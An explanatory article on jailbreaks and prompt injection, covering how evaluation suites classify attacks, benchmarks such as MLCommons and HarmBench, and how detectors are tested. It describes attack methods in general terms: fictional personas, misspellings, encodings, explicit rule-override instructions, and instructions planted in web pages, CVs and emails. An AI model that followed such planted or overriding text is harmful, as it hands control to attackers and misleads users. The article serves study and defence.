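# Jailbreaks and prompt injection: how evaluation suites classify attacks and how detectors catch them

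## What jailbreaks and prompt injections are

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are inputs that attackers write to misuse large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build chatbots, search assistants and office software on these models. Attackers use jailbreaks to try to make a model produce material that its safety rules forbid, and prompt injections to try to make it follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. Both work through ordinary language, so an attacker needs no access to the model's code and often little technical skill. Developers use evaluation suites, which are fixed sets of test cases with procedures and grading rules, to measure how often the attacks succeed. They use detectors to try to catch attacks on deployed systems.

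### One sequence of tokens

When someone types a question into a shopping assistant, the model receives more than that question. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, usually come first, followed by the earlier conversation and the new message. If the assistant can search or call other software, the input also includes the retrieved documents and tool outputs. The application joins all of this into one text and splits it into tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the result as a single continuous stream, which for some models also includes their own earlier reasoning.

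Model makers put role tags around each part of the input to label it as system, user or tool text. They also train the model to give the system prompt priority over the user's text and to treat tool output as information, never as instructions. Training makes a model more likely to respect this ranking, but nothing in the sequence enforces it. Ye and colleagues examined the internal activations of several models and found that how a passage sounds can outweigh the tag around it.

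Prompt injection resembles a known problem in databases. Programs query databases using a language called SQL, and if a program pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, a "username" containing SQL commands runs as commands. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately and the database never executes the text. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) hoped for the same fix in language models, with separate fields for instructions and data. One OpenAI model already had separate fields, but text in the data field could still override the instruction. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that the fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

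In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that engineers can enforce a boundary between data and instructions in a database because it handles them by different processes. A language model has no such boundary, because it handles both by predicting the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which an outsider tricks a privileged program into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. On this view, developers should expect some injections to work and should limit what the model can do when one does.

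That argument gives good reason to doubt that any prompt format or training method will close the gap completely, but only testing can show how often a particular attack will succeed against a particular system.

### Three kinds of attack

A *jailbreak* is an input meant to make a model produce output that its safety rules forbid. For example, if a chatbot trained not to insult real people refuses to write an insult, the user might ask for it again as dialogue for a rude character in a play, hoping the fictional frame changes the answer. The user is the attacker, and the target is a restriction that the chatbot's maker put on its output. The same definition covers more serious cases, such as attempts to get help with violent crime.

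*Direct prompt injection* is text typed by the user that tries to override the developer's instructions. The best-known example dates from September 2022, when Riley Goodside told GPT-3, then a leading OpenAI model, to translate some English into French. The English included an instruction to drop the translation and print a joke phrase, and GPT-3 printed the phrase. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks, and got the same result. Users of a translation service built this way could have made it do something else, so its developer would have lost control of the application even though the output was harmless and broke no safety rule.

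*Indirect prompt injection* places the instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool output. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise kettle reviews, and one page includes a sentence telling AI assistants to recommend a particular brand. If the model follows that instruction, the user sees a confident recommendation and has no reason to suspect it. David C gives the example of a recruiter's program that scores CVs. Without logging in to the recruiter's system, a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the program to approve it.

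The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks mainly by who the attacker is. In a direct attack, the attacker is the primary user. In an indirect attack, the attacker is a third party, and the user is often the victim. An attack can do more damage when the model is an agent, meaning a language model that can act through tools, for instance by sending email or running code. A summariser that obeys a planted sentence writes a bad summary, whereas an email agent that obeys one might forward private messages to a stranger. According to David C, the most damage an attack can do is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

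### Early history

Researchers reported prompt injection before it had a settled name. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the AI security company privately reported it to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt the same day. Preamble sent more examples and suggestions for reducing the risk later that month, then published its account on 22 September. A Twitter user had used the phrase "prompt injection" on 13 May, but it caught on only after Willison proposed it on 12 September, the day after Goodside's examples appeared, by analogy with SQL injection. Within days, Twitter users got a recruitment startup's GPT-3 bot, which replied to any post about remote work, to recite its own instructions and issue absurd threats.

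In all of these cases the attacker typed the text that went into the model. In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that don't require this. They were concerned that companies were connecting models to search engines, email and code repositories, which let an attacker leave instructions where a model was likely to retrieve them, without accessing the victim's system. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion software and on applications they had built with GPT-4. In one demonstration, text hidden from human visitors to a web page influenced the Bing sidebar when the sidebar read the page.

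Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running untrusted code, and they sorted the threats by consequence: data theft, fraud, intrusion, spreading malware, manipulated content and loss of service. The demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible against real products, but they were qualitative and gave little idea of how often an attack would work. Researchers later built evaluation suites to measure this.

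### The dispute over definitions

Writers on the subject agree much more on examples of these attacks than on what to call them. Some treat jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), written for MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, defines a jailbreak as a prompt that a user writes to get round safety constraints while the model is in use. It calls jailbreaking a special case of prompt injection, limited to evading safety policy. According to the programming site Real Python, the security non-profit OWASP held much the same view in the 2025 edition of its list of risks.

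Willison (2024) rejects this and complains that people write "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. He proposed a test for telling the two apart, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces. Under this test, injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking is an attack on the model's own safety filters. Sander Schulhoff long regarded jailbreaking as a subset of injection but gave up that view after an online discussion (*Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, 2024).

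Two cases support Willison's view. A person who talks to a bare model, with no developer's prompt, can jailbreak the model but has no trusted text to override. The kettle page overrides the user's request without involving a safety rule. A defender of the MLCommons definition could still call the first case an injection by treating safety training as a kind of higher-ranking instruction, but then "injection" would cover nearly any input that makes a model misbehave and would lose the idea of mixed sources that gave the attack its name.

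In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison faulted an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy for misclassifying jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks and direct injections under a broader heading, "direct prompting attack". A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that aims to get round limits on the model's output. In a direct injection, the user's instructions join higher-trust instructions such as the system prompt. Since NIST defines jailbreaks by their aim and direct injections by where the text goes, one message can be both. NIST does not keep to this scheme strictly, as its discussion of indirect injection also lists jailbreaking as a technique for replacing the system prompt. Ye and colleagues also describe an overlap, and count a jailbreak as an injection only if it impersonates a higher-ranking role.

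Jailbreaks and prompt injections seem best described as overlapping categories. A planted document that tries to extract forbidden content is both, because "jailbreak" refers to the attacker's goal and "injection" to how the attacker's text comes to influence the model.

The choice of definition matters most when someone interprets a test score. Maple and colleagues restrict their benchmark to single messages from a user. They explicitly exclude instructions that arrive through retrieved documents, tool outputs or uploaded files, because such attacks involve several components and make it unclear where a piece of text came from. If jailbreaks count as prompt injections, a vendor could still describe a good score on this benchmark as resistance to prompt injection, even though no test case contained a document. A buyer looking for an email assistant would learn almost nothing from that score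 about the main danger, which is instructions in the emails the assistant reads.

Keeping the terms apart leads to two tests that measure success differently. A jailbreak test counts answers with forbidden content, and an injection test counts cases in which the model carried out the attacker's task. The kettle recommendation would count as a failure only in the injection test, because its text is innocuous. But a jailbreak suite and a suite for planted instructions could both leave out Goodside's translation trick, because it produces no forbidden content and involves no third party's document.

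### Hazard, attack and risk

Maple and colleagues distinguish three further terms that people often confuse. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, defined by the type of content or outcome, such as advice on violent crime or a breach of privacy. An *attack* is the means of bringing the hazard about, such as disguised wording or a fictional persona. *Risk* combines the likelihood of a harmful outcome with its severity.

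Hazards and attacks vary independently. The play-script trick could serve a request for insults or for something dangerous, and a person who wants the dangerous thing could try many other tricks. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, sorts its results by hazard, which shows what kinds of harmful content a model produces. It doesn't show which methods of attack the model resists, because a suite has to sort the attacks themselves to show that.

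Risk also depends on the deployment. The same planted sentence poses little risk in a tool that only summarises but much more in an agent that can make payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners put prompt injection at the top of OWASP's list for the third year running, despite relatively few recorded incidents of it. OWASP (2026) says this edition of the list draws on thousands of real AI security incidents of all kinds. The ranking is compatible with the low count because an incident count helps to estimate the likelihood of an attack but hardly its severity. The count is also probably too low for indirect injection, because a victim may never notice that a summary or recommendation was wrong.

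### Evaluation suites and detectors

An evaluation suite runs before a system's release, or periodically afterwards alongside the live system. The people who build the suite choose its cases, so they know which ones are attacks. A detector is any component that labels an input, an output or an action as a suspected attack. It works on live traffic, where nobody has marked the attacks in advance. It also has to produce a label while a user waits, and its mistakes affect real people.

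NIST makes the same distinction between evaluation and interventions during deployment, and warns that both have limits. An evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment and may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find. Detectors can themselves be attacked, and those that rely on language models may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

Developers can test a detector by running it on an evaluation suite. Each item is either an attack or harmless, and the detector either flags it or lets it pass, which gives four possible outcomes.

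| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Rate for the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | Caught attack (true positive) | Missed attack (false negative) | Recall = caught attacks ÷ all attacks |
| **Harmless item** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass (true negative) | False-positive rate = false alarms ÷ all harmless items |

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that a grader, which can be a rule, program, model or person, counts as successful. The rate cannot be calculated from the table alone, because an attack that the detector misses may still fail against the model.

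Suppose a suite sends 200 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests to a chatbot that blocks whatever its input detector flags. The detector flags 180 of the attacks and 20 of the harmless requests, so its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 2%. The other 20 attacks reach the model, which refuses 12 and complies with 8, so the attack success rate is 8 out of 200, or 4%. If the developer swapped in a model that complied with all 20, the attack success rate would rise to 10%, while the detector's recall would stay at 90%.

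## How attacks are sorted into categories

An attack success rate is an average over the attacks a suite's builders chose. Suppose the 8 successes among 200 attacks in the earlier example all came from ten attacks that disguise a word by misspelling it. The chatbot then has one serious weakness, which is not apparent from the overall rate of 4%. Another suite of 200 with a hundred misspelling attacks could give the same chatbot a rate of about 40%. Sorting attacks into categories lets testers report a rate for each kind and check that a suite does not consist mostly of one kind.

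Researchers and standards bodies disagree about what the categories should be. In *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) counted 1,488 categories in 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes. They report that the schemes of NIST, OWASP and the US research organisation MITRE share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection.

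### Four ways of sorting

Organisations that manage risk tend to sort attacks by the harm they could cause. OWASP's list for language-model applications includes prompt injection alongside outcomes such as the disclosure of sensitive information. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2e2025, classifies attacks by who the attacker is and by what the attacker wants, which may be to disrupt a service, corrupt its output, extract private information or use the model for a forbidden purpose.

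In their February 2026 methodology for MLCommons, Maple and colleagues class both as risk-centred frameworks. They consider such categories useful for risk registers, audits and explaining a problem to people outside the field, but too coarse for building a test. Disguised spelling and an invented persona can both be classed as "policy evasion", so a developer who learns that policy evasion succeeded 30 times can't tell which of the two to work on.

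ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, sorts them by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage of an operation. Tactics include reconnaissance, gaining access and stealing data, and ATLAS lists specific techniques under the tactics they serve. This is useful to an investigator who has found a planted instruction in an email agent's inbox and wants to know what the attacker may have done before and might do next. It is less informative about a single message to a chatbot, because that message may be the whole operation.

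*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) sorts jailbreaks by which of two training failures they exploit. In the first, *competing objectives*, the attacker sets a model's training aims against each other. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker can try to make a refusal look like a failure to follow instructions. The second, *mismatched generalisation*, arises because a model learns its general abilities from a far wider range of text than its safety training covers. The model may therefore be able to interpret a harmful request in an unusual form but fail to refuse it.

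Developers can respond to mismatched generalisation by adding prompts in unusual forms to the safety training, whereas competing objectives call for a change in how the model weighs them. But either label is a theory about the model, and nobody can determine it from the prompt alone. The same prompt might exploit both failures, or a different one in each model.

Maple and colleagues instead sort attacks by how the attacker manipulates the prompt. Testers can see most of these manipulations in the text and deliberately write more of the same kind. The categories also relate fairly directly to defences, because a filter that scans plain words and a model that resists personas deal with different manipulations.

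### The MLCommons taxonomy

Maple and colleagues collected attacks from academic databases and practitioners' lists, covering 2015 to 2025. They included the lists because several important techniques had circulated online before anyone published a paper on them. They drafted a hierarchy and revised it until each attack fitted exactly one lowest-level category, or *leaf*. The final hierarchy has four families, eight categories and 17 leaves.

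*Perturbation* changes the spelling or wording of a request without changing its meaning. An attacker might alter a few characters or swap a sensitive term for a euphemism. These changes mainly affect keyword checks and simple classifiers that have learned to recognise familiar phrasing.

*Encoding Abuse* changes how the request is represented. The attacker might write it in a code, add characters that a human reader can't see, or place it inside a data format. The model can still recover the request, but checks that inspect only ordinary text, without first converting the input to a standard form, may miss it.

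*Overt Carriers* leave the request in readable language. The attacker adds an explicit instruction to ignore the rules, or a persona or template under which the rules supposedly do not apply. Nothing is hidden from an input filter, so these attacks largely test whether the model's own safety training holds up against the added text.

*Composition and Ordering* changes the arrangement of a prompt. The attacker may put harmless context around a request or divide the request into pieces that look harmless individually. The words in each piece can be ordinary, so a check that examines one passage at a time may pass all of them. Only a check on the whole input has much chance of detecting their combined meaning.

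Maple and colleagues divide each of the four families in two, which gives the eight categories. They separate hand-made perturbations from those designed for reuse, character tricks from structured wrappers, direct overrides from role-play and templates, and misleading context from the assembly of fragments.

The division within Perturbation, between hand-made edits and those found by automated search, is the least convincing. Maple and colleagues say that a prompt's category should depend only on what a labeller can observe in the prompt. But the two kinds of edit can look identical, and the labeller would then have to know how the prompt was made to tell them apart. Damianakis and Psounis avoid this problem by recording the search method separately from how the text is constructed.

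The taxonomy follows six design requirements, which Maple and colleagues derived from the needs of a benchmark and from faults they saw in earlier schemes.

| Requirement | Rule for the taxonomy | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only scope | Cover only what an attacker can do in a single prompt to a model in use | Testers can't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the training data or a connected tool |
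| Mechanism first | Sort by method of manipulation before anything else | Different manipulations share a label, which hides the defence that failed |
| One leaf per prompt | Give each prompt exactly one lowest-level category | Double counting inflates coverage and spoils comparisons between releases |
| Consistent splitting | Use a single criterion each time a category divides | Neighbouring categories overlap, and new attacks have no clear place |
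| Executable categories | Tie every category to prompts that testers can run | Categories remain too abstract to test |
| Coverage of major families | Include all the main kinds of manipulation | A model can score well by resisting a few famous tricks |

Maple and colleagues compared eight earlier prompt-focused schemes with these six requirements, and none met more than three. Their own taxonomy met all six, as expected, because they wrote the requirements and the taxonomy together. The comparison shows that the taxonomy suits a benchmark of single prompts, but an investigator or a risk manager could reasonably start from different requirements.

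Maple and colleagues exclude instructions planted in documents or tool outputs, as well as attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation. Later turns in such an attack depend on how the model answered earlier ones, which makes it hard to label one prompt or repeat a test exactly. Maple and colleagues also exclude tampering with training data, faults in the surrounding software and attacks whose success depends on deceiving a person. Attacks that work by switching languages are also excluded, although the sixth requirement mentions translation among the manipulations that a taxonomy should cover.

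MLCommons presented the February taxonomy as groundwork and said it was not a benchmark release. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), released in October, kept the taxonomy unchanged. It implemented attacks from at least one leaf in each of the eight categories but did not try to cover all 17 leaves. Role-play and template attacks, along with structured wrappers, had the highest average success rates.

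### One label or several

Because each prompt is assigned to only one leaf, the category totals for 100 prompts add up to 100, and two organisations that apply the rules correctly to the same prompts should calculate the same rates. When a prompt combines several techniques, Maple and colleagues file it under the dominant one. If no technique clearly dominates, they set the prompt aside for a future version of the taxonomy.

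Combined attacks are probably not rare. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes jailbreaks as usually combining several distinct techniques. For prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks, using six broad classes and 34 techniques. The median template belonged to two classes and used three techniques, and only 38.3% belonged to a single class.

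These figures somewhat overstate the difficulty for MLCommons. Damianakis and Psounis studied injections, which MLCommons covers only in part. They also count even an ordinary command under one of their six classes, while an MLCommons labeller would not count it as an additional technique. Even so, a single dominant technique probably doesn't explain most attacks.

In *SoK*, a review of 272 studies of jailbreaks and defences, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) give each attack method every label that applies, arguing that a single dominant label would hide combinations of techniques. Their scheme first separates attacks that need only the public interface from those that also need access to the model's internal workings. Attacks through the public interface are classed as modifying the prompt, searching automatically for better prompts, using other models as assistants, spreading the attack over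 several turns or exploiting particular weaknesses of the model. Two linked taxonomies cover defences and the vulnerabilities that attacks exploit.

Maple and colleagues object that overlapping categories weaken agreement between labellers. The evidence is mixed. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model apply their multi-label scheme, then compared 300 of its results with labels the first author had assigned without seeing the model's. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the match was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. So a multi-label scheme can produce consistent labels. But the human labeller had helped design the scheme, and the comparison gives little evidence about whether two unconnected organisations would agree.

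A more serious drawback is that multiple labels make success rates hard to interpret. If a prompt with three labels succeeds, it counts as a success in all three categories, even if only one of the techniques mattered. Testers would have to remove the techniques one at a time to find out which. A suite could record every label and mark one as primary, which would preserve the totals and keep a record of which techniques were combined.

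Neither approach helps much when a category contains only a few attacks. The October benchmark reports results for eleven attacks, fewer than two per category on average. Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks against 11 models and found that leaving out a single method could reverse one category's apparent advantage over another. The high rates for role-play and wrappers in the MLCommons results may therefore reflect the particular attacks chosen as much as the categories.

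### One attack under each scheme

For example, a user might tell a chatbot to answer as a rude character, ask the character to insult a real person, and misspell the most offensive word, all in a single message. The table shows the label this message would probably get under each scheme.

| Scheme | Label | What a defender can learn from the label |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Prompt injection | The incident belongs on the risk register under that heading; the trick remains unknown |
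| NIST | Direct prompting attack, with a jailbreak as its aim | The user is the attacker, so checks on retrieved documents would not have helped |
| MITRE ATLAS | Jailbreak, as a way of evading defences | Where the message fits in a longer operation, if there is one |
| Wei and colleagues | Competing objectives for the role, mismatched generalisation for the misspelling | Safety training may have two separate weaknesses |
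| Maple and colleagues | Overt Carriers, role-play and templates | Which success rate the case counts towards, and which tests to repeat after a repair |
| Hong and colleagues | Obfuscation and encoding, plus a behavioural vulnerability to role-play | Both the spelling and the role need attention |

The MLCommons label leaves out the misspelling, which could mislead a developer. If the developer added a spelling corrector and the same message then failed, the results would show better resistance to role-play, even though the model handled roles no differently. The labels from Hong and colleagues would include the misspelling, but they would not show which technique had made the original attack work.

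The category also depends on small differences in wording. If the user asked for a scene containing a rude character instead of telling the chatbot to become one, a labeller could plausibly choose Composition and Ordering, because the fiction would then be context around the request.

### Which attacks the benchmarks cover

Taxonomies can also help researchers find attacks that nobody tests. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) audited public benchmarks for such gaps. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every attack that someone could carry out on a model in use from 932 papers dated 2023 to 2026, which produced 6,366 mentions. After merging duplicates and alternative names, they had 2,521 groups of attacks, which they sorted into a taxonomy with 507 leaves.

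The merging was a large task because researchers name attacks inconsistently. GCG, an automated method of searching for text that defeats a model's safety training, appears under 29 names in 376 papers. Counting names would greatly exaggerate the variety of known attacks, and a defence that seemed to stop several attacks might have stopped the same one under several names.

Gemini also did nearly all of the sorting. Reviewers checked 200 of its labels and judged 92% correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 95%. Iyer and colleagues then compared the choices of two experts on 115 attacks, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

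κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means the experts agreed no more often than chance would predict, and a kappa of 1 means they always agreed. At the level of individual leaves, they agreed on 70.4% of the attacks and kappa was 0.70. The two figures are almost equal because chance agreement is rare with 507 options.

One expert accepted 92% of Gemini's labels, but the other accepted only 72%, mostly because the stricter expert wanted the most specific leaf available. The 92% accuracy figure therefore seems to overstate how often Gemini found the best leaf. Gemini seems more reliable on the broad categories, since only two of the 16 errors in the sample of 200 put an attack in the wrong one.

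For the audit, Iyer and colleagues used a simpler grid. Its four rows are the attacker's targets, adapted from STRIDE, an established framework for analysing software threats. Its six columns are the kinds of defence an attack gets past. *Instructional* attacks defeat the ranking of instructions, *persuasion* defeats safety training, and *obfuscation* defeats input filters. *Cross-modal* attacks use images or sound to avoid protections designed for text. *Indirect injection* crosses the boundary between trusted and untrusted sources, and attacks on *model internals* interfere with the model's computations.

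They placed three benchmarks on this grid: HarmBench, which tests for jailbreaks, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents for obedience to planted instructions.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Getting past safety rules** | HarmBench (partial) | HarmBench | HarmBench | HarmBench (partial) | None | None |
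| **Hijacking systems and tools** | None | None | None | None | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | None |
| **Stealing information** | None | None | None | None | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | None |
| **Disrupting a service** | None | None | None | None | None | None |

Together the benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, two of which HarmBench covers only partially. Three more jailbreak benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, added no new cells. In the grid by Iyer and colleagues, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells and HarmBench shares none with them, although the paper says that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common. The results of the two agent benchmarks can therefore be compared with each other but not checked against HarmBench's.

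The rude-character message belongs in the top row, but it could go under persuasion because of the role or under obfuscation because of the misspelling. When Iyer and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-sort 200 attacks, it chose the same row as Gemini 94.5% of the time but the same cell only 80.5% of the time. The most common disagreement over columns was between persuasion and obfuscation. HarmBench covers both cells, so in this case the choice would not affect the conclusion about coverage.

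The cells are not equally common or equally harmful, so covering six out of 24 doesn't mean that benchmarks miss three-quarters of the danger. Benchmarks cover about 80% of the leaves, because researchers have concentrated on the same attacks as the benchmarks. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because, they argue, a neglected threat would naturally have few leaves. That is a fair objection to the 80% figure, but a count of cells still doesn't measure risk. They also acknowledge that the grid could have been drawn differently. Merging a few columns would raise the percentage of cells covered without adding any tests.

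The model-internals column deserves particular caution because many of its attacks require access to a model's internal workings, which a user of a commercial chatbot does not have. A benchmark of prompts can't reasonably include those attacks. Without the column, coverage would be six of 20 cells.

The empty row for disrupting a service is a stronger finding, because rearranging the columns would not fill it. One published attack makes reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. A benchmark that examines only the content of answers would miss this attack, even though the operator would pay for the extra computation. Testers would also need to measure cost and delay.

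The map of the literature is approximate for other reasons too. Iyer and colleagues added 106 of the 507 leaves themselves, from other security literature or by reasoning about possible threats, and no paper in their collection mentions those attacks. The collection came from a database with no published rules for including papers. It contained only 8 of 26 relevant attack papers cited by an independent survey, although it included papers that cited the other 18 and covered their techniques. A manual check of 13 papers also found that Gemini had missed 9 of 85 attacks, all of them lesser-known.

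Forcing each leaf of the taxonomy into a single cell can distort the map. The taxonomy has no leaves for stealing information through indirect injection, which Iyer and colleagues describe as a gap in the papers they collected. Yet this is one of the two cells that both InjecAgent and AgentDojo test. The most likely explanation is that attacks that hijack an agent to steal data were placed in the hijacking row. The coverage results are less vulnerable to such errors than the attack counts, because Iyer and colleagues placed the benchmarks by reading their documentation.

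### Giving a detector the taxonomy

If categories describe real patterns in attacks, a detector might perform better when given them. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Guarding the Guardrails* at Sapienza University of Rome, using conversations of the kind that MLCommons excludes. They asked 48 master's students to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, in two-hour sessions. The students' nine tasks included eliciting biased statements, obtaining harmful information and making the model reveal a secret word. They produced 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian, with about three adversarial messages in each. The attack succeeded in 185 of the dialogues.

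In a study published in the proceedings of the 2026 IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI, Giarrusso and colleagues sort the techniques into seven families: impersonation and fiction, claims of special privilege, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, conflicting goals and data poisoning. They link conflicting goals to Wei and colleagues' competing objectives, and obfuscation to mismatched generalisation. They use "data poisoning" to mean misleading material that the attacker introduces during the conversation, often gradually, rather than in its usual sense of tampering with training data.

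Most dialogues received more than one label, further evidence that attackers combine techniques. Of the seven families, data poisoning succeeded most often (17.2%) and obfuscation least often (9.4%). Dialogues in which students simply made the request succeeded 6.4% of the time. These rates come from students attacking one small model, so they would be a poor guide to a larger model's weaknesses.

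To test detection, Giarrusso and colleagues selected 91 successful attacks, showed the user's messages to GPT-5, a much more capable model from OpenAI, and asked it whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 60 of the 91 attacks (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with the taxonomy in its instructions. It recognised 13 attacks only with the taxonomy and two only without it. If the taxonomy made no difference and the cases were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

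The improvement in recall is probably real for these dialogues, but it does not show that GPT-5 became a better detector. The test contained no harmless conversations, so it could not measure false positives. A long description of jailbreak techniques may have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation, and a detector that flagged every conversation would have scored 100%. Giarrusso and colleagues had also refined the taxonomy using observations from the same challenge that supplied the test cases. A fairer test would mix new attacks with harmless conversations that involve role-play, persuasion or fiction.

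GPT-5 remained poor at identifying the techniques themselves. In a separate test, Giarrusso and colleagues asked it to name the successful techniques in each dialogue and compared its answers with their own labels. Its average recall for the seven families rose from 0.22 to 0.26 with the taxonomy, so it still missed roughly three-quarters of the families they had labeled.

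## How a jailbreak test is built and run

Testers turn a list of attack categories into a test by applying the attacks to specific requests, sending them to a model and grading the answers. MLCommons testers send each harmful request twice, first in plain words and then in attack form, and compare the grades of the two answers. MLCommons first carried out the whole process, from choosing the requests to publishing the results, in October 2026 with version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Benchmark.

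### From seed prompt to graded pair

Testers call the plain request a seed prompt. Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 public prompts from AILuminate and sent them to 12 models. They kept a prompt only if at least two models answered it unsafely, which suggested that it asked for something harmful. Of those, they preferred prompts that most models answered safely, because a jailbreak is meant to get an answer to a request the model would otherwise refuse. Two reviewers then chose 24 prompts for each of 11 hazards, 264 in total, favouring short, direct requests that would be easy to rewrite.

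The team next implemented 12 published attacks, one of which they later left out of the results because the grader could not handle it. They tried different versions of each attack on about 15 other prompts and three models, and kept the versions that worked best. MLCommons has a rule against testing a model that helped to build or tune the attacks, because that would be unfair to the model. One such model, Qwen 2.5 7B, was tested anyway, and Maple and colleagues warn that its result may look worse than it should.

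Suppose one seed asks for a false and damaging article about a named politician. A tester sends it to a model in a new conversation, the model refuses, and the grader marks the answer safe. Software then rewrites the request using one of the attacks, for example as lines for a fictional character, and sends it to the same model in another new conversation with the same settings. The model writes the article, and the grader marks the answer unsafe. The underlying request, the model and the grading rules are the same, so the attack probably made the difference. One pair can't prove this, because a model may answer the same prompt differently if asked again, but a consistent difference over hundreds of pairs is unlikely to be due to chance.

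Maple and colleagues ran these pairs on eight open-weight models (models anyone can download), chosen mainly by number of downloads. They left out closed models such as Claude and Gemini, partly to stop vendors from keeping the private attack prompts and partly because the vendors' terms of service may forbid such tests.

### The resilience gap

MLCommons summarises the pairs in a figure called the resilience gap, which it introduced in version 0.5 of the benchmark:

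resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain seeds − share of safe answers under attack

Suppose a model answers 190 of 200 plain seeds safely (95%), but only 150 safely (75%) when the same seeds are in attack form. The resilience gap is 20 percentage points. The attack success rate is 25%, but the model also answered 5% of the plain seeds unsafely, so the attack accounts for only 20 of those 25 points.

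A small gap is a good result only if the baseline score is also high. A second model might score 80% on the plain seeds and 75% under attack. Its gap is only 5 points, but it gives as many unsafe answers under attack as the first model.

The gap also hides changes that cancel out. In the first example, 44 answers might have turned from safe to unsafe while 4 turned from unsafe to safe. The gap would still be 20 points (40 of 200 answers), and a reader who saw only that figure would not know that the attack form sometimes made the model more cautious.

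According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the average gap for the 39 text models in version 0.5 was 19.81 points, and 35 of them received a lower safety grade under attack. In version 1.0, attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 points. MLCommons changed the models, seeds, attacks and grader between the two releases, so the smaller gap doesn't show that models became safer. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 average.

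Attacks made the most difference for hazards that models usually refuse. For violent crimes, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while for sexual content it fell from an already high 20.31% to 17.67%. The baselines are imprecise because each hazard has only 192 baseline answers, from 24 seeds and eight models. The 1.56% for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers.

Three of the five larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers with an attack than without one. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may have failed to understand a disguised request, that the grader may have failed to decode a disguised answer, or that the model may have recognised the attack and refused because of its form. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

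The negative gap for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is especially hard to accept as a sign of strength. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that low-skill attackers succeeded against the same model 98% to 100% of the time in every domain it tested. The two organisations used different requests and attacks, which may explain much of the disagreement. The MLCommons average could also hide a single attack that nearly always works, and an attacker would use that one. MLCommons does not publish results for each attack on each model, so outsiders can't check this.

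### The test sets of 2024

Much of this approach builds on three benchmarks from 2024, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench. HarmBench gave researchers a common way to compare automated attack methods, using trained classifiers to mark each attempt as a success or failure. JailbreakBench set a standard list of 100 harmful behaviours and standard assumptions about what an attacker can do. It also required researchers to publish the prompts their attacks produced so that others could repeat the test.

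A model that does not refuse may still give a vague or useless answer, and counting that answer as a success exaggerates how well the attack works. StrongREJECT therefore grades how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether the model refused.

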